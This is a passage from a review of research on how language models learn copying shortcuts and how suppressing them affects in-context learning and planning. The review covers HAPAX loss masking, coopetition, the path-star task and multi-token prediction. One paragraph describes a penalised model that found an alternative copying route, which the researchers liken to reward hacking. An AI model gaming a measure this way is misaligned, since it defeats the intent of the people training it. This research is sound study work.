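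In-context learning did not consistently improve. Across 14 standard benchmarks, the best snippet-trained model at 1 billion parameters averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for the ordinary model. On 19 tasks that test in-context learning more directly, such as capitalising a word, the ordinary model was clearly the best at that size.

The ordinary model also relied more on its induction heads. Removing the strongest ones from the 1-billion-parameter models lowered the ordinary model's score on these tasks by 19.5% and the others' scores by 8.7% to 14.5%. Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced redundant copying heads, so losing some mattered less. But the measurements are noisy, and removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its score by 17%.

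The weaker results at 1 billion parameters could be a sign of competition, but the snippets also replaced natural text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, was 14.9 in every snippet-trained model of this size and 14.1 in the ordinary one. One of the snippet-trained models saw snippets that repeated the tokens in reverse order, and it showed almost no backward copying. The loss of natural text therefore explains the weaker results at least as well as competition does, and Sabry and Belz acknowledge the problem.

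Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead changed how much certain existing samples contributed to training. They estimated which samples did most to strengthen induction heads in Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. Many were highly repetitive pieces of code or markup. Duplicating these samples while the heads were forming made the heads appear sooner, and removing the samples from the gradient made the heads appear later. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

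In-context learning rose and fell with the induction heads, and Chen and colleagues consider this direct causal evidence of a link. But like Olsson and colleagues, they measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls later in a text. Yin and Steinhardt had found that this measure and accuracy after worked examples depend on different heads. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether copying helps or hinders function vector heads.

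### Suppressing the easy mechanism during training

The most direct test is to start two runs from the same checkpoint, suppress the easy mechanism in one, and compare how the harder skill develops. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls these experiments forked runs. Şahin and colleagues suppress copying with HAPAX, which uses loss masking throughout training.

Suppressing the easy mechanism measures its net effect on the harder one, because it removes any help along with any competition. If both are large, they could cancel out. The method of suppression may also do damage of its own, and the result can depend on when it is applied, as with syntactic attention, which is both a competitor and a prerequisite.

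An intervention must also change the supposed competitor, which limits what we can conclude from a study of loss plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks where the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. In the main task, a one-layer model reads 16 numbers, then outputs the first number followed by the sum modulo 17 of each neighbouring pair.

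During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly but mostly repeated a single token after that. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80% of its output tokens matched the token that followed. Its internal vectors at different positions also became nearly parallel.

The researchers intervened on attention rather than on the habit of repeating tokens, so they did not directly test whether that habit causes the plateau. When they multiplied the attention to the correct positions by 10 from the start, the model repeated itself less and learned faster. Multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged both the repetition and the plateau. Freezing the attention weights and embeddings at their fully trained values removed any significant plateau, but freezing the feed-forward layer at its trained values did not.

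These interventions show that learning where to attend is a bottleneck. None of them reduced repetition without also changing attention, so they don't test whether repetition itself slows learning. The model may simply output repetition until it can find the right inputs.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) supports the bottleneck explanation on other tasks. In one case, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps but converged in under 1,000 when the researchers biased its attention towards the correct pattern. However, this bias gives the model part of the solution, so the speed-up does not show what the model would gain if a competing mechanism were removed.

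### Strategy coopetition

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues showed in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) that two mechanisms can help each other and compete at the same time, which they call "coopetition". They trained transformers with two attention layers of eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image for the network to label. One of the first two images always belonged to the same class as the third, and each of the 12,800 classes kept its label throughout training.

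The network could find the answer in two ways. With in-context learning, it matches the third image to the similar one and copies the label after that image, much as an induction head does. With recall, it uses a stored pairing of character and label, and copies that label from wherever it appears in the sequence. Singh and colleagues call this "context-constrained in-weights learning", because the pairing is stored in the network's weights but the label must be present in the sequence. They swapped the two labels to tell which strategy dominated. A network using in-context learning gives the swapped label, while one using recall gives the original.

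In-context learning became dominant first. The two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and recall then took over.

Both strategies used the second layer to copy a label to the output, but the first layer's heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own. At any checkpoint after the initial stage of learning, the researchers could swap in the second layer from the end of training with little change in the network's behaviour. When they kept the first layer fixed from some checkpoint onwards, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

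To test whether the shared layer helps, the researchers trained networks on data that only in-context learning could solve. Networks starting from scratch were stuck on a long plateau, but those given the second layer of a finished network learned quickly, even though the finished network had switched to recall.

The finished network had used in-context learning earlier, so its second layer might have kept something from that period. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with layers from a network trained only on data that required recall. In-context learning emerged only if the layer was taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Partial training on recall had built something that in-context learning could use, and further training made the layer too specialised.

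The competition appeared when recall-only networks were moved to data that allowed both strategies. Networks moved early developed in-context learning for a while before recall took over again, while those moved late never developed it. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports similar competition, with almost every model either developing an induction head or memorising. It attributes this to a small early lead, which can decide the outcome regardless of which mechanism would eventually predict better.

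In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the slower strategy helped the faster one to appear. Networks also learned recall from data on which in-context learning was useless, so in-context learning was not a prerequisite for recall. It may still speed up or slow down the learning of recall when the data allows both.

Their mathematical model shows why the answer is not obvious. Three vectors, a, b and c, represent in-context learning, while d, b and c represent recall. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer. Each strategy has an error E, the squared distance between the product of its vectors and a target, and the two errors combine as

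loss = (E_context + μ) × E_recall + α‖a‖²‖d‖².

The formula multiplies the two errors, so reducing either one lowers the loss. When μ is above zero, in-context learning alone cannot bring the loss to zero, which favours recall in the long run. The last term represents competition for the first layer by penalising the presence of both a and d. Singh and colleagues gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each to make recall develop more slowly. With μ and α both set to 0.1, the simulation reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning.

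The formula also produces gradient starvation, because the signal that trains d is proportional to E_context + μ. If E_context starts at 1, this multiplier falls from 1.1 to 0.1 once the network has fully learned in-context learning. The last term adds competition by pushing d towards zero while a is large. But d gets little useful signal until the shared parts, b and c, begin to match their targets, and in-context learning helps to train them. Suppressing in-context learning would remove the starvation and the competition, but also some of the training of b and c, so it could help or hurt recall.

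Singh and colleagues built the model to reproduce behaviour they had already seen, so its resemblance to the real network is weak evidence on its own. But the model also showed recall getting slightly worse for a short time as in-context learning formed, and they then found the same effect in the real network's loss curves.

If μ is zero, the faster strategy should persist because the slower one no longer has a long-term advantage. A further experiment tested this prediction by approximating that case. It made the matching image in the sequence identical to the one the network had to label, which made in-context learning easier. In-context learning then persisted in the small networks and showed no sign of fading in 12-layer ones. In the formula, this corresponds to a perfect shortcut, where recall gets no further training once E_context reaches zero.

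## Removing the training reward for copying

Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training, but this is hard to do directly because a network can form new ones. HAPAX, the method of Şahin and colleagues, instead removes most of the reward for forming them. The researchers trained one language model normally and another with a loss that ignored the tokens an induction head could have predicted. The second model was much worse at copying than the first but still learned abstractive tasks. It did not learn them sooner, but it usually performed better on them after the same amount of training.

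### Which tokens the loss ignores

When a pair of neighbouring tokens repeats within a training text of up to 2,048 tokens, HAPAX drops the prediction error on the second token of the repeated pair. An induction head could have predicted that token.

In the sequence A B C A B D, HAPAX masks the second B because it completes the pair A B, which has already occurred. The second A stays in the loss because it follows the first C in the text, so an induction head has no earlier C to match. D also stays in the loss, because an induction head at the second B would match the first B and wrongly predict C. When a whole sentence repeats, usually only its first token stays in the loss, since every later token completes a pair that has occurred before.

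If U is the set of positions that remain in the loss and |U| is their number, then

loss = (1 / |U|) × Σ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), for t in U.

The model still reads the masked tokens, so it can use a repeated token to predict a later one.

Şahin and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch, using Pythia's architecture, settings and training data, a public text collection called the Pile. The mask covered 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens. To check the result at a larger scale, they also trained two models with 2.8 billion parameters on 52.4 billion tokens. The smaller models stopped at step 19,900, about 14% of the way through the standard Pythia schedule, so the experiment can't show how they would compare after full training.

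Near-repeats can still reward copying under this rule. For example, "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, but the model represents them similarly. A stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, also masks these near-repeats. It removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss, including some that have little to do with copying.

### How far copying fell

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues gave each model 1,000 sequences, each with 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 of them again, and checked whether it predicted the 25th. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower with HAPAX than in the ordinary model, and 89% lower with the stricter mask. The models also became worse at repeating passages from Wikipedia.

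At step 5,000, a control run that masked random tokens still completed 93.5% of the random sequences correctly, compared with 13.3% for HAPAX. HAPAX's weaker copying is therefore unlikely to result simply from having almost a third fewer tokens to learn from.

The control also predicted unseen text about as well as the ordinary model. Both had a loss of about 2.7, while the HAPAX model's loss was 3.76. If this difference comes entirely from the 31.7% of tokens that copying could predict, the HAPAX model's loss on those tokens is about 3.4 higher on average. It would then typically give the correct token about one-thirtieth of the probability that the ordinary model does.

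In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 attention heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, with scores spiking early in training and then declining. With HAPAX, only one head passed 80%, and its score rose gradually over about 1,800 steps. Some of the remaining heads attended to the right position but did not copy from it. The researchers ablated each of the ten highest-scoring heads and found that six had been lowering the probability of the correct repeat, compared with two in the ordinary model.

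Some prefix matching survived, probably because an induction head depends on an earlier head that records the previous token, and such records have other uses, such as joining pieces of words. When the researchers inserted the output of a layer containing one of these earlier heads, taken from the ordinary model at step 5,000, into an untrained model, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of ordinary training, so some heads have a slight tendency to match prefixes even before training.

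### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

The researchers tested the models on 34 abstractive tasks, with five worked examples in each prompt. The algorithmic tasks include capitalising a word, and the linguistic tasks involve giving a word's plural, past tense, synonym or antonym. The knowledge tasks include naming a country's capital, and the translation tasks involve translating single words into English. In the sentence-level tasks, the model identifies the topic of a news story or the sentiment of a passage, or answers a common-sense question.

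Even in an abstractive task, a model can sometimes copy the correct answer if there are few possible answers, because one of the worked examples may have the same answer. The researchers therefore ran each task twice, once with randomly chosen examples (the standard test) and once with examples that never contained the correct answer (the target-excluded test). The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the ordinary model first and HAPAX second.

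| Task family | 1B, standard | 1B, target excluded | 2.8B, standard | 2.8B, target excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (8 tasks) | 28.6 → 27.3 | 25.7 → 31.7 | 25.1 → 30.0 | 23.2 → 34.8 |
| Linguistic (4) | 30.3 → 39.8 | 30.3 → 39.9 | 36.1 → 41.8 | 36.1 → 41.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 → 18.8 | 12.4 → 21.4 | 21.4 → 24.9 | 16.5 → 28.3 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 → 6.1 | 4.3 → 6.1 | 9.6 → 13.3 | 9.6 → 13.3 |
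| Sentence-level (3) | 39.2 → 9.4 | 4.7 → 18.1 | 41.2 → 23.2 | 12.7 → 55.6 |
| All (34) | 20.6 → 19.5 | 15.1 → 22.1 | 23.0 → 25.2 | 18.4 → 30.3 |

On the standard test, HAPAX was slightly behind at 1 billion parameters and slightly ahead at 2.8 billion. With the target excluded, it was ahead in every family at both sizes. On this test, HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks with a statistically significant difference at 1 billion parameters, and on all 29 such tasks at 2.8 billion.

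The ordinary model's high sentence-level scores came mostly from repeating labels in the prompt. At 1 billion parameters, its sentiment accuracy was 64.6% on the standard test but 2.7% when no example contained the correct label. When the task was to identify which of four instruments a musician plays, its accuracy fell from 23.9% to zero.

Naming capitals is a more meaningful comparison because most countries have different capitals, so the examples rarely contain the answer. HAPAX raised accuracy from 29.6% to 42.3% in the smaller model and from 48.7% to 61.4% in the larger one. Neither HAPAX model's score changed when the researchers excluded the target.

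HAPAX did not make abstractive skills appear earlier. In the main runs, target-excluded accuracy began to rise at about the same time in both 1-billion-parameter models. The same happened in two further pairs of runs that started from different random parameters, where both models stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then improved together. The gain from HAPAX is therefore higher accuracy after the same amount of training. If onset were defined as reaching 15% accuracy, HAPAX would probably have the earlier onset, because the ordinary model only just reaches 15% by the end of its run, but this would be another way of describing HAPAX's higher accuracy.

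These results also bear on Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function vector heads. Function vector heads still developed under HAPAX and remained important for abstractive tasks, so they don't require many strong induction heads to appear suddenly first. However, the HAPAX model still had a few weaker induction heads, and a small amount of induction might be enough to help function vector heads develop.

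### What HAPAX made worse

The HAPAX model did much worse on extractive tasks, which is unsurprising because copying can solve many of them. When asked to pick the first of three words, the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. Across the 28 extractive tasks, average accuracy fell from about 51% to 30%. HAPAX did significantly better on only one of them, picking out an abstract concept from a list of five words. At 2.8 billion parameters, it did significantly worse on all 28.

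The higher overall loss is also a serious drawback, since ordinary text contains many repeated names, phrases and quotations. A model trained this way would be a poor choice for answering questions about a document.

HAPAX did improve the models' own writing. The researchers had each model continue 100 short passages, which another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated. It rated the ordinary model's writing as not fluent 84% of the time, and the HAPAX model did much better. The ordinary model often repeated itself, and in one case it wrote "St. Louis" until it reached the length limit. Given the same opening, the HAPAX model wrote grammatical sentences, although it described the woman in the passage as a member of professional football, baseball and basketball teams.

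The stricter mask did more harm. Across all abstractive tasks at 1 billion parameters, accuracy on the standard test fell to 10.9%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. With the target excluded, accuracy was 12.8%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Translation was the exception. Its accuracy rose to 7.9%, compared with 6.1% under the standard mask and 4.3% for the ordinary model.

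Results on the linguistic tasks were mixed, with accuracy falling from 63.9% to 23.4% on plurals but rising from 0.7% to 7.3% on antonyms. One possible reason for the drop is that a plural nearly repeats its singular, so a mask that removes near-repeats may remove much of the text that teaches plurals. Translations are usually less similar to the original words than plurals are to their singulars.

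### Why the usual measure tracked copying

HAPAX appears to conflict with earlier evidence that in-context learning depends on induction heads, but much of that evidence used a different measure. Olsson and colleagues used the fall in loss later in a text, which Yin and Steinhardt call the token-loss difference:

token-loss difference = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀,

where L₅₀ and L₅₀₀ are the average losses at the 50th and 500th tokens. A positive value means that the model predicts better when it has more text to draw on.

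In one of the extra runs, the ordinary model's token-loss difference rose to 0.45 by step 1,600 and then settled at about 0.42. The HAPAX model's difference stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then turned negative. By this measure, the HAPAX model's in-context learning got worse even as its accuracy on abstractive tasks improved.

The measure can behave this way because later tokens are more likely to be repeats. Suppose repeats make up a fraction r₅₀ of tokens at position 50 and r₅₀₀ at position 500, and that the model's loss is L_repeat on repeats and L_new on other tokens, regardless of position. Then

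L₅₀ − L₅₀₀ = (r₅₀₀ − r₅₀) × (L_new − L_repeat).

As an invented example, suppose repeats rise from 20% of tokens to 35%, and both models have a loss of 3.5 on new tokens. If the ordinary model has a loss of 0.5 on repeats, its token-loss difference is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. If the HAPAX model has a loss of 4.5 on repeats, its token-loss difference is −0.15. The measure would clearly separate the two models, even though neither is better at using the earlier text to predict new tokens.

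Şahin and colleagues therefore recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The sudden jump disappeared, and both models improved gradually, with no statistically significant difference between them. Both were still learning to use context in ways other than literal copying, but the standard measure had mostly reflected copying.

The same problem affects Chen and colleagues' finding that in-context learning weakens when induction heads do, since their score also depends heavily on repeated text. Their result is mostly about predicting repeated text, while the HAPAX result is about abstractive tasks, so both can be right.

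### Other explanations for the gain

Part of the gain on abstractive tasks may come from something other than better learning. The explanations below are inferences from the masking rule and the published scores, since the main runs do not separate them.

HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also discourages it. For any possible next token v, the gradient of the loss with respect to v's score before the softmax is p(v) − 1 if v comes next and p(v) if it does not. Training therefore raises v's probability in the first case and lowers it in the second. If an earlier continuation repeats 40% of the time, these two effects balance in ordinary training when the model gives the copied token a probability of 0.4. HAPAX removes every case where copying is right but keeps those where it is wrong, so only the downward effect remains and the best probability for the copied token is zero. This could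 explain why several heads lowered the probability of correct repeats.

This tendency not to repeat raises scores on the target-excluded test. Removing the correct answer from the examples raised the HAPAX model's overall accuracy from 19.5% to 22.1% at 1 billion parameters, and from 25.2% to 30.3% at 2.8 billion. The removal should not make the task easier for a model that merely lacks the ability to copy.

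The sentiment task, for example, has two possible labels, so when the five examples exclude the correct one, they all show the other. A model that has learned the usual labels and avoids repetition could answer correctly without using the passage. The larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% on the standard test and 86.7% when the examples excluded the correct label.

The common-sense questions have a similar flaw. Each has five lettered options. If the letters are equally common, a model could ignore the question, pick a letter absent from the example answers, and be right about 59% of the time. The larger HAPAX model's score of 44.3%, against 14.0% for the ordinary model, is therefore poor evidence of common sense. The three sentence-level tasks together account for nearly a third of the larger model's total gain when the target is excluded.

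The translation and linguistic tasks provide cleaner evidence. Accuracy in both families is almost identical on the two tests because the examples rarely contain the answer. A model also cannot translate correctly just by avoiding words already in the prompt, since thousands of other English words remain. Across these 12 tasks, HAPAX raised accuracy by an average of about 4 points at each model size, compared with 7 and 12 points across all target-excluded tasks. The difference was significant on eight of the 12 tasks for the smaller model and ten for the larger one, and all the significant differences favoured HAPAX.

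Even this smaller gain might come from skills that the ordinary model also has but that copying hides. The ordinary model might be able to translate a word but repeat an earlier word instead. For this to explain the whole translation gain, copying would have to spoil nearly three in ten of the translations it could otherwise get right. That seems possible for a model that repeats itself so often. Testing the ordinary models on these tasks with their copying heads switched off would help determine whether copying hides these skills.

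The loss on tokens that copying could not predict is ambiguous for the same reason. It was lower with HAPAX, but an ordinary model that assigns 40% probability to a copied token has only 60% left for all other tokens. When the copied token is wrong, this adds −log 0.6, or about 0.51, to the model's loss. A model that never copies avoids this added loss even if it is no better at distinguishing the correct token from the other candidates.

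HAPAX also gives the remaining tokens more weight, because it divides the total loss by the number of unmasked tokens. Each one counts 1 / (1 − 0.317), or about 1.46, times as much as in the ordinary run. The model might do better on other tasks because of this extra weight. Pythia's optimiser, Adam, would cancel much of the effect if all the gradients grew by the same factor, but masking also changes which tokens contribute to the gradient. A useful control would keep the repeated tokens in the loss and give the others 1.46 times their usual weight.

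A more neutral mask would drop every prediction that follows a token seen earlier in the text, whether copying would be right or wrong. This would remove the reward for copying without penalising it, but it would probably also discard more than half of the training signal. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that about 60% of tokens in a popular collection of educational web pages had already appeared within the preceding 4,000 or so.

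The small number of runs is another limitation. The main accuracy comparison uses one pair of models at each size. The significance tests compare answers to individual questions, so they don't measure how much two ordinary models might differ because of their random starting parameters. The two extra pairs of 1-billion-parameter models, trained for 18,000 steps on different hardware, reproduced the drop in prefix matching and the similar timing of abstractive skills.

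The random-mask comparison at step 5,000 also came too early to show how masking random tokens would affect abstractive accuracy by step 19,900, since abstractive skills had started to appear only at around step 3,000 in the extra runs. It does show that random masking does not prevent copying.

### Why penalties and resets failed

Before settling on HAPAX, Şahin and colleagues tried to suppress induction heads more directly. They first added a penalty for the attention pattern that defines them:

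total loss = prediction loss + λ × average prefix-matching score over all heads,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. When they measured the score on random repeated tokens, the model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but still copied in natural text. When they measured it on the training text itself, prefix matching fell in both settings, but the model could still repeat random tokens.

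The penalty removed the usual attention pattern, but the model found another way to copy. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head at the second "cat" would normally attend to "sat". The penalised model attended one position further along, to "on". The earlier head had stored the previous token, "sat", at that position, so the model could presumably read the answer there.

They next reset heads in a model with 160 million parameters. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score passed 0.3, they replaced its parameters with random ones. The model ended up with about three times as many induction heads as an ordinary model. They suspect that Adam, which carries part of its recent updates forward, kept pushing heads in the same direction. When they also cleared Adam's stored values for those heads, training stalled and prefix matching increased in every head.

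Removing only the most influential training data also has a limited effect. When Chen and colleagues removed the samples that did most to strengthen induction heads, the heads formed later but eventually became about as strong as usual. Their scores kept rising even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples while the heads were forming. Almost any text contains some repetition, so the remaining samples still rewarded copying.

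In all these cases, copying continued to lower the prediction loss. The penalty and the resets targeted a visible sign of copying, and the model learned another way to get the same benefit. HAPAX was more effective because it changed what training rewarded across the whole dataset. Şahin and colleagues compare the penalised model's behaviour to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. Their mask still depends on an imperfect definition of copying, as near-repeats show.

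*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence about penalties. Its prompts define endings for invented words. For example, "big" might add "-or", "one" might add "-um" and "many" might add "-nak", with "zud-or-um" given as the form for "big one zud". When asked for "big many wug", the model should answer "wug-or-nak". If it copies the ending of the closest example, it will write "wug-or-um" instead.

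A partly trained model with 360 million parameters was trained further, with a penalty on the ten heads that most favoured copying for attending to the misleading ending. Those heads almost stopped attending to it, but the ending still influenced the model's choice between the two answers more than the requested word "many" did, and the model never produced the correct form on its own. The copied ending must have been reaching the output through other heads.

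Practice was much more effective. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers replaced 3% of the continued training text with documents that defined endings and then used them. The probability of the copied answer, relative to the correct one, fell from 0.82 to nearly zero within 50 million tokens. By then the model wrote the correct form 56% of the time, and by the end of training it almost always did.

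Yang and colleagues conclude that unblocking the correct answer is not enough, because the model has to build it. Their experiment is consistent with the HAPAX result, because ordinary text gives models plenty of practice with capitals and plurals but very little with combining invented endings. Suppressing copying can help a model use or strengthen skills that the remaining text already teaches, but it can't make up for missing practice. When Yang and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same kind of documents, the models mastered the invented endings but did not reliably improve on other tests of combining rules.

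## Hiding the input that a shortcut needs

HAPAX leaves repeated text in the input but removes the reward for copying it. The opposite approach keeps the reward and hides the input that the shortcut depends on. Researchers have tried this in planning tasks, where teacher forcing shows a model the earlier steps of the correct answer, and in imitation, where a record of recent events shows a model what the expert has just done.

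### A planning task with a built-in cheat

In the path-star task, several arms lead out from one start node. The prompt lists the edges (the connections between nodes) in random order, then names the start node and a goal at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the start node to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task as a minimal test of looking ahead.

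Suppose the start node is 5 and the arms are 5→8→2→9, 5→3→7→1 and 5→6→4→0. The prompt might list the edges as

7→1, 5→8, 4→0, 3→7, 2→9, 5→6, 8→2, 5→3, 6→4

and name 1 as the goal. The answer is 5, 3, 7, 1, which is easy to find by working backwards. Only one edge ends at 1, and it comes from 7. Only one ends at 7, and it comes from 3, which is next to the start.

In this example, teacher forcing reveals the following:

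| Node to predict | Path shown so far | Edges leaving the last node shown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5→8, 5→3, 5→6 |
| 7 | 5, 3 | 3→7 |
| 1 | 5, 3, 7 | 7→1 |

Only the first prediction depends on the goal. For the others, the model can look up the one edge that leaves the last node shown, using a mechanism much like an induction head. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. The lookup works equally well on a wrong arm. If the path shown were 5, 8, the model would continue with 2 and 9.

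Once the model has learned the lookup, its loss on this example is about 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) at the first node and almost zero at the later nodes. This differs from the gradient starvation described earlier because the lookup cannot predict the first node, so the error there remains. The lookup does remove the error on the later nodes, which could have taught the model to trace an arm backwards one step at a time. The model then has to learn the whole trace from a single target, the first node.

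Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is very hard because the first node is correct only if every step of the trace is correct. If a trace has four steps and the model could use any of ten operations at each step, only one combination in 10,000 gives the correct node, and getting three steps right doesn't lower the loss. They show that under these assumptions search time grows exponentially with the length of the path. The assumptions can fail, for example if the path is very short or if earlier training has favoured repeating the same operation.

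### Teacherless training

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer (GPT-Mini), a pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (a recurrent network) on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. For graphs with two to ten arms, all three models fitted the training data perfectly but did no better on new graphs than choosing an arm at random. Up to 500 passes over the data did not help the models that took less compute to train, so their accuracy levelled off at a low value and was not just slow to rise.

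The researchers checked that the models used the lookup by starting each answer with a random neighbour of the start node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed the arm containing that neighbour to its end at least 95.9% of the time, wherever it led.

The researchers then removed the lookup with teacherless training, which others had proposed as a way to speed up text generation. It replaces every answer token in the input with the same dummy token, written here as $, but keeps the correct answer as the target:

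ordinary loss = −Σ log p(rᵢ | prompt, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

teacherless loss = −Σ log p(rᵢ | prompt, $, …, $).

The model also receives dummy tokens as input when it is tested. The table gives the percentage of paths that were entirely correct, and path lengths include the start node. In the reversed version, the model is trained with ordinary teacher forcing to write the path from the goal back to the start.

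| Arms × nodes per path | GPT-2 Large, ordinary | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed | GPT-Mini, ordinary | GPT-Mini, teacherless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 49.8 | 99.9 |
| 2 × 10 | – | 98.8 | – | – | 0.0 |
| 2 × 20 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 49.1 | 0.0 |
| 5 × 5 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 | 19.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 × 5 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| 20 × 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

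Teacherless training worked very well in four of six settings for GPT-2 Large and one for GPT-Mini. Mamba scored zero in all six, which brought the total to 5 successes in 18 cases. Zero is worse than guessing, because a model that picks an arm at random and follows it is sometimes right. In the failures, hiding the path removed the lookup shortcut, but the model didn't learn anything better. In most of them, it could not even fit its training data.

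On graphs with five arms, where the method worked, GPT-2 Large became accurate on the later nodes first, as we would expect if it was learning to trace back from the goal.

When the model writes the path in reverse, looking up a single edge is a correct solution at every step, because only one edge leads into each node. The lookup is a shortcut only when the model writes the path forwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a milder version of this pattern in three-digit addition, where teacherless training needed fewer examples than the usual format but slightly more than writing the digits in reverse.

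### Removing a cheat or adding supervision

Teacherless training removes the lookup and also makes predicting the later nodes practice at tracing backwards. With the path hidden, the model has to find 7 as the node before the goal, which is also a step in finding 3.

Another experiment by Bachmann and Nagarajan separates these effects. They trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, so there was no lookup to learn and no practice from later nodes. Accuracy stayed near chance, at 50.2% with two arms and 18.9% with five. The lookup therefore harms learning by using up the supervision from later nodes, and removing the lookup is not enough if that supervision is also lost.

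Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found the same with smaller transformers. None of 11 runs learned the first node alone, for any number of arms from two to five. But teacher forcing succeeded in every run when the prompt kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph. Frydenlund later pointed out that a model could find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, so this success is weak evidence of planning.

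The stronger challenge came in a second paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, in which Frydenlund (2025) trained small transformers on a constant supply of new graphs. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with nine nodes. Training succeeded on small graphs when the prompt could name any node on the correct arm as the goal, although the later nodes were as easy to look up as before.

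This helps because the model can learn the trace in stages and then apply it to goals at the end of an arm. In the example above, if the goal is 3, the first node is the goal itself. If the goal is 7, the model must go back one step, and if it is 1, two steps. Training on paths of different lengths also worked, presumably for the same reason.

Together, these experiments cover all four combinations of the two changes:

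| Supervision for tracing backwards | Lookup available | Lookup unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace only | Ordinary training fails | Training on the first node alone fails |
| Shorter traces as well | Varied goals work on small graphs | Teacherless training works in 5 of 18 cases |

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models and data differ between papers, but it suggests that supervising the intermediate steps matters more than whether the cheat is available. Frydenlund concludes that blocking the cheat is not critical and that Bachmann and Nagarajan's broader doubts about next-token prediction are unfounded, or at least extremely limited. The two sides mostly agree on the mechanism, since both attribute the failure to supervision lost to the lookup.

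Frydenlund also found that some attempts to add supervision failed. In one, the model had to begin by listing each arm's first node alongside its last. Only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. The models could identify and sort the nodes at both ends but could not match them up, so they had trouble following an arm even when they did not have to choose one.

All the successful remedies worked less well as the graphs grew, and they were sensitive to the setup. When Frydenlund tried varied goals with a fixed dataset, 100 possible node labels and the question after the graph, all as in the original experiments, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. These experiments show that the task can be learned with teacher forcing, but not that the remedies produce a general ability to search.

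### Predicting several tokens ahead

A less drastic way to add supervision is multi-token prediction. The model has several output heads on top of shared layers, with the first predicting the next token, the second the token after that, and so on. With k heads, the loss at position t is

−(1/k) × Σ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ), for m from 1 to k.

Training still uses teacher forcing, and only the first head generates the answer afterward. At the start node, the second head must predict a node whose predecessor it has not been given, so it can't find that node by looking up a single edge.

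Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 training examples, predicting just two tokens gave 100% accuracy. Next-token prediction stayed at 50% however much data they used.

The second head provides something like Frydenlund's shorter traces. On the path s, a, b, c, goal, when the model has seen the path up to b, the second head's target is the goal, which is in the prompt. At a, the target is c, one step back from the goal, and at s it is b, two steps back. The first head then has to go three steps back to find a. At a, the model could instead find c with two forward lookups, but at s it cannot choose between the arms without the goal.

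Huang and colleagues also tested whether multi-token prediction does more than avoid the cheat. They used trees that branch at every intermediate node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Next-token prediction improved on these trees with more data or larger models, but multi-token prediction was still better in most settings.

They also compared the methods on two harder problems. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it finds true or false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

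| Task | Next token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.27 | 60.36 | 63.20 | 62.75 | 64.93 |
| 3-SAT | 10.40 | 28.17 | 69.50 | 82.83 | 87.47 |

The gain is very large on 3-SAT and small on Countdown. In both tasks, the model gets extra targets as well as a different route to the answer, so these scores do not isolate the effect of blocking a shortcut.

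### How the extra target leads to backward reasoning

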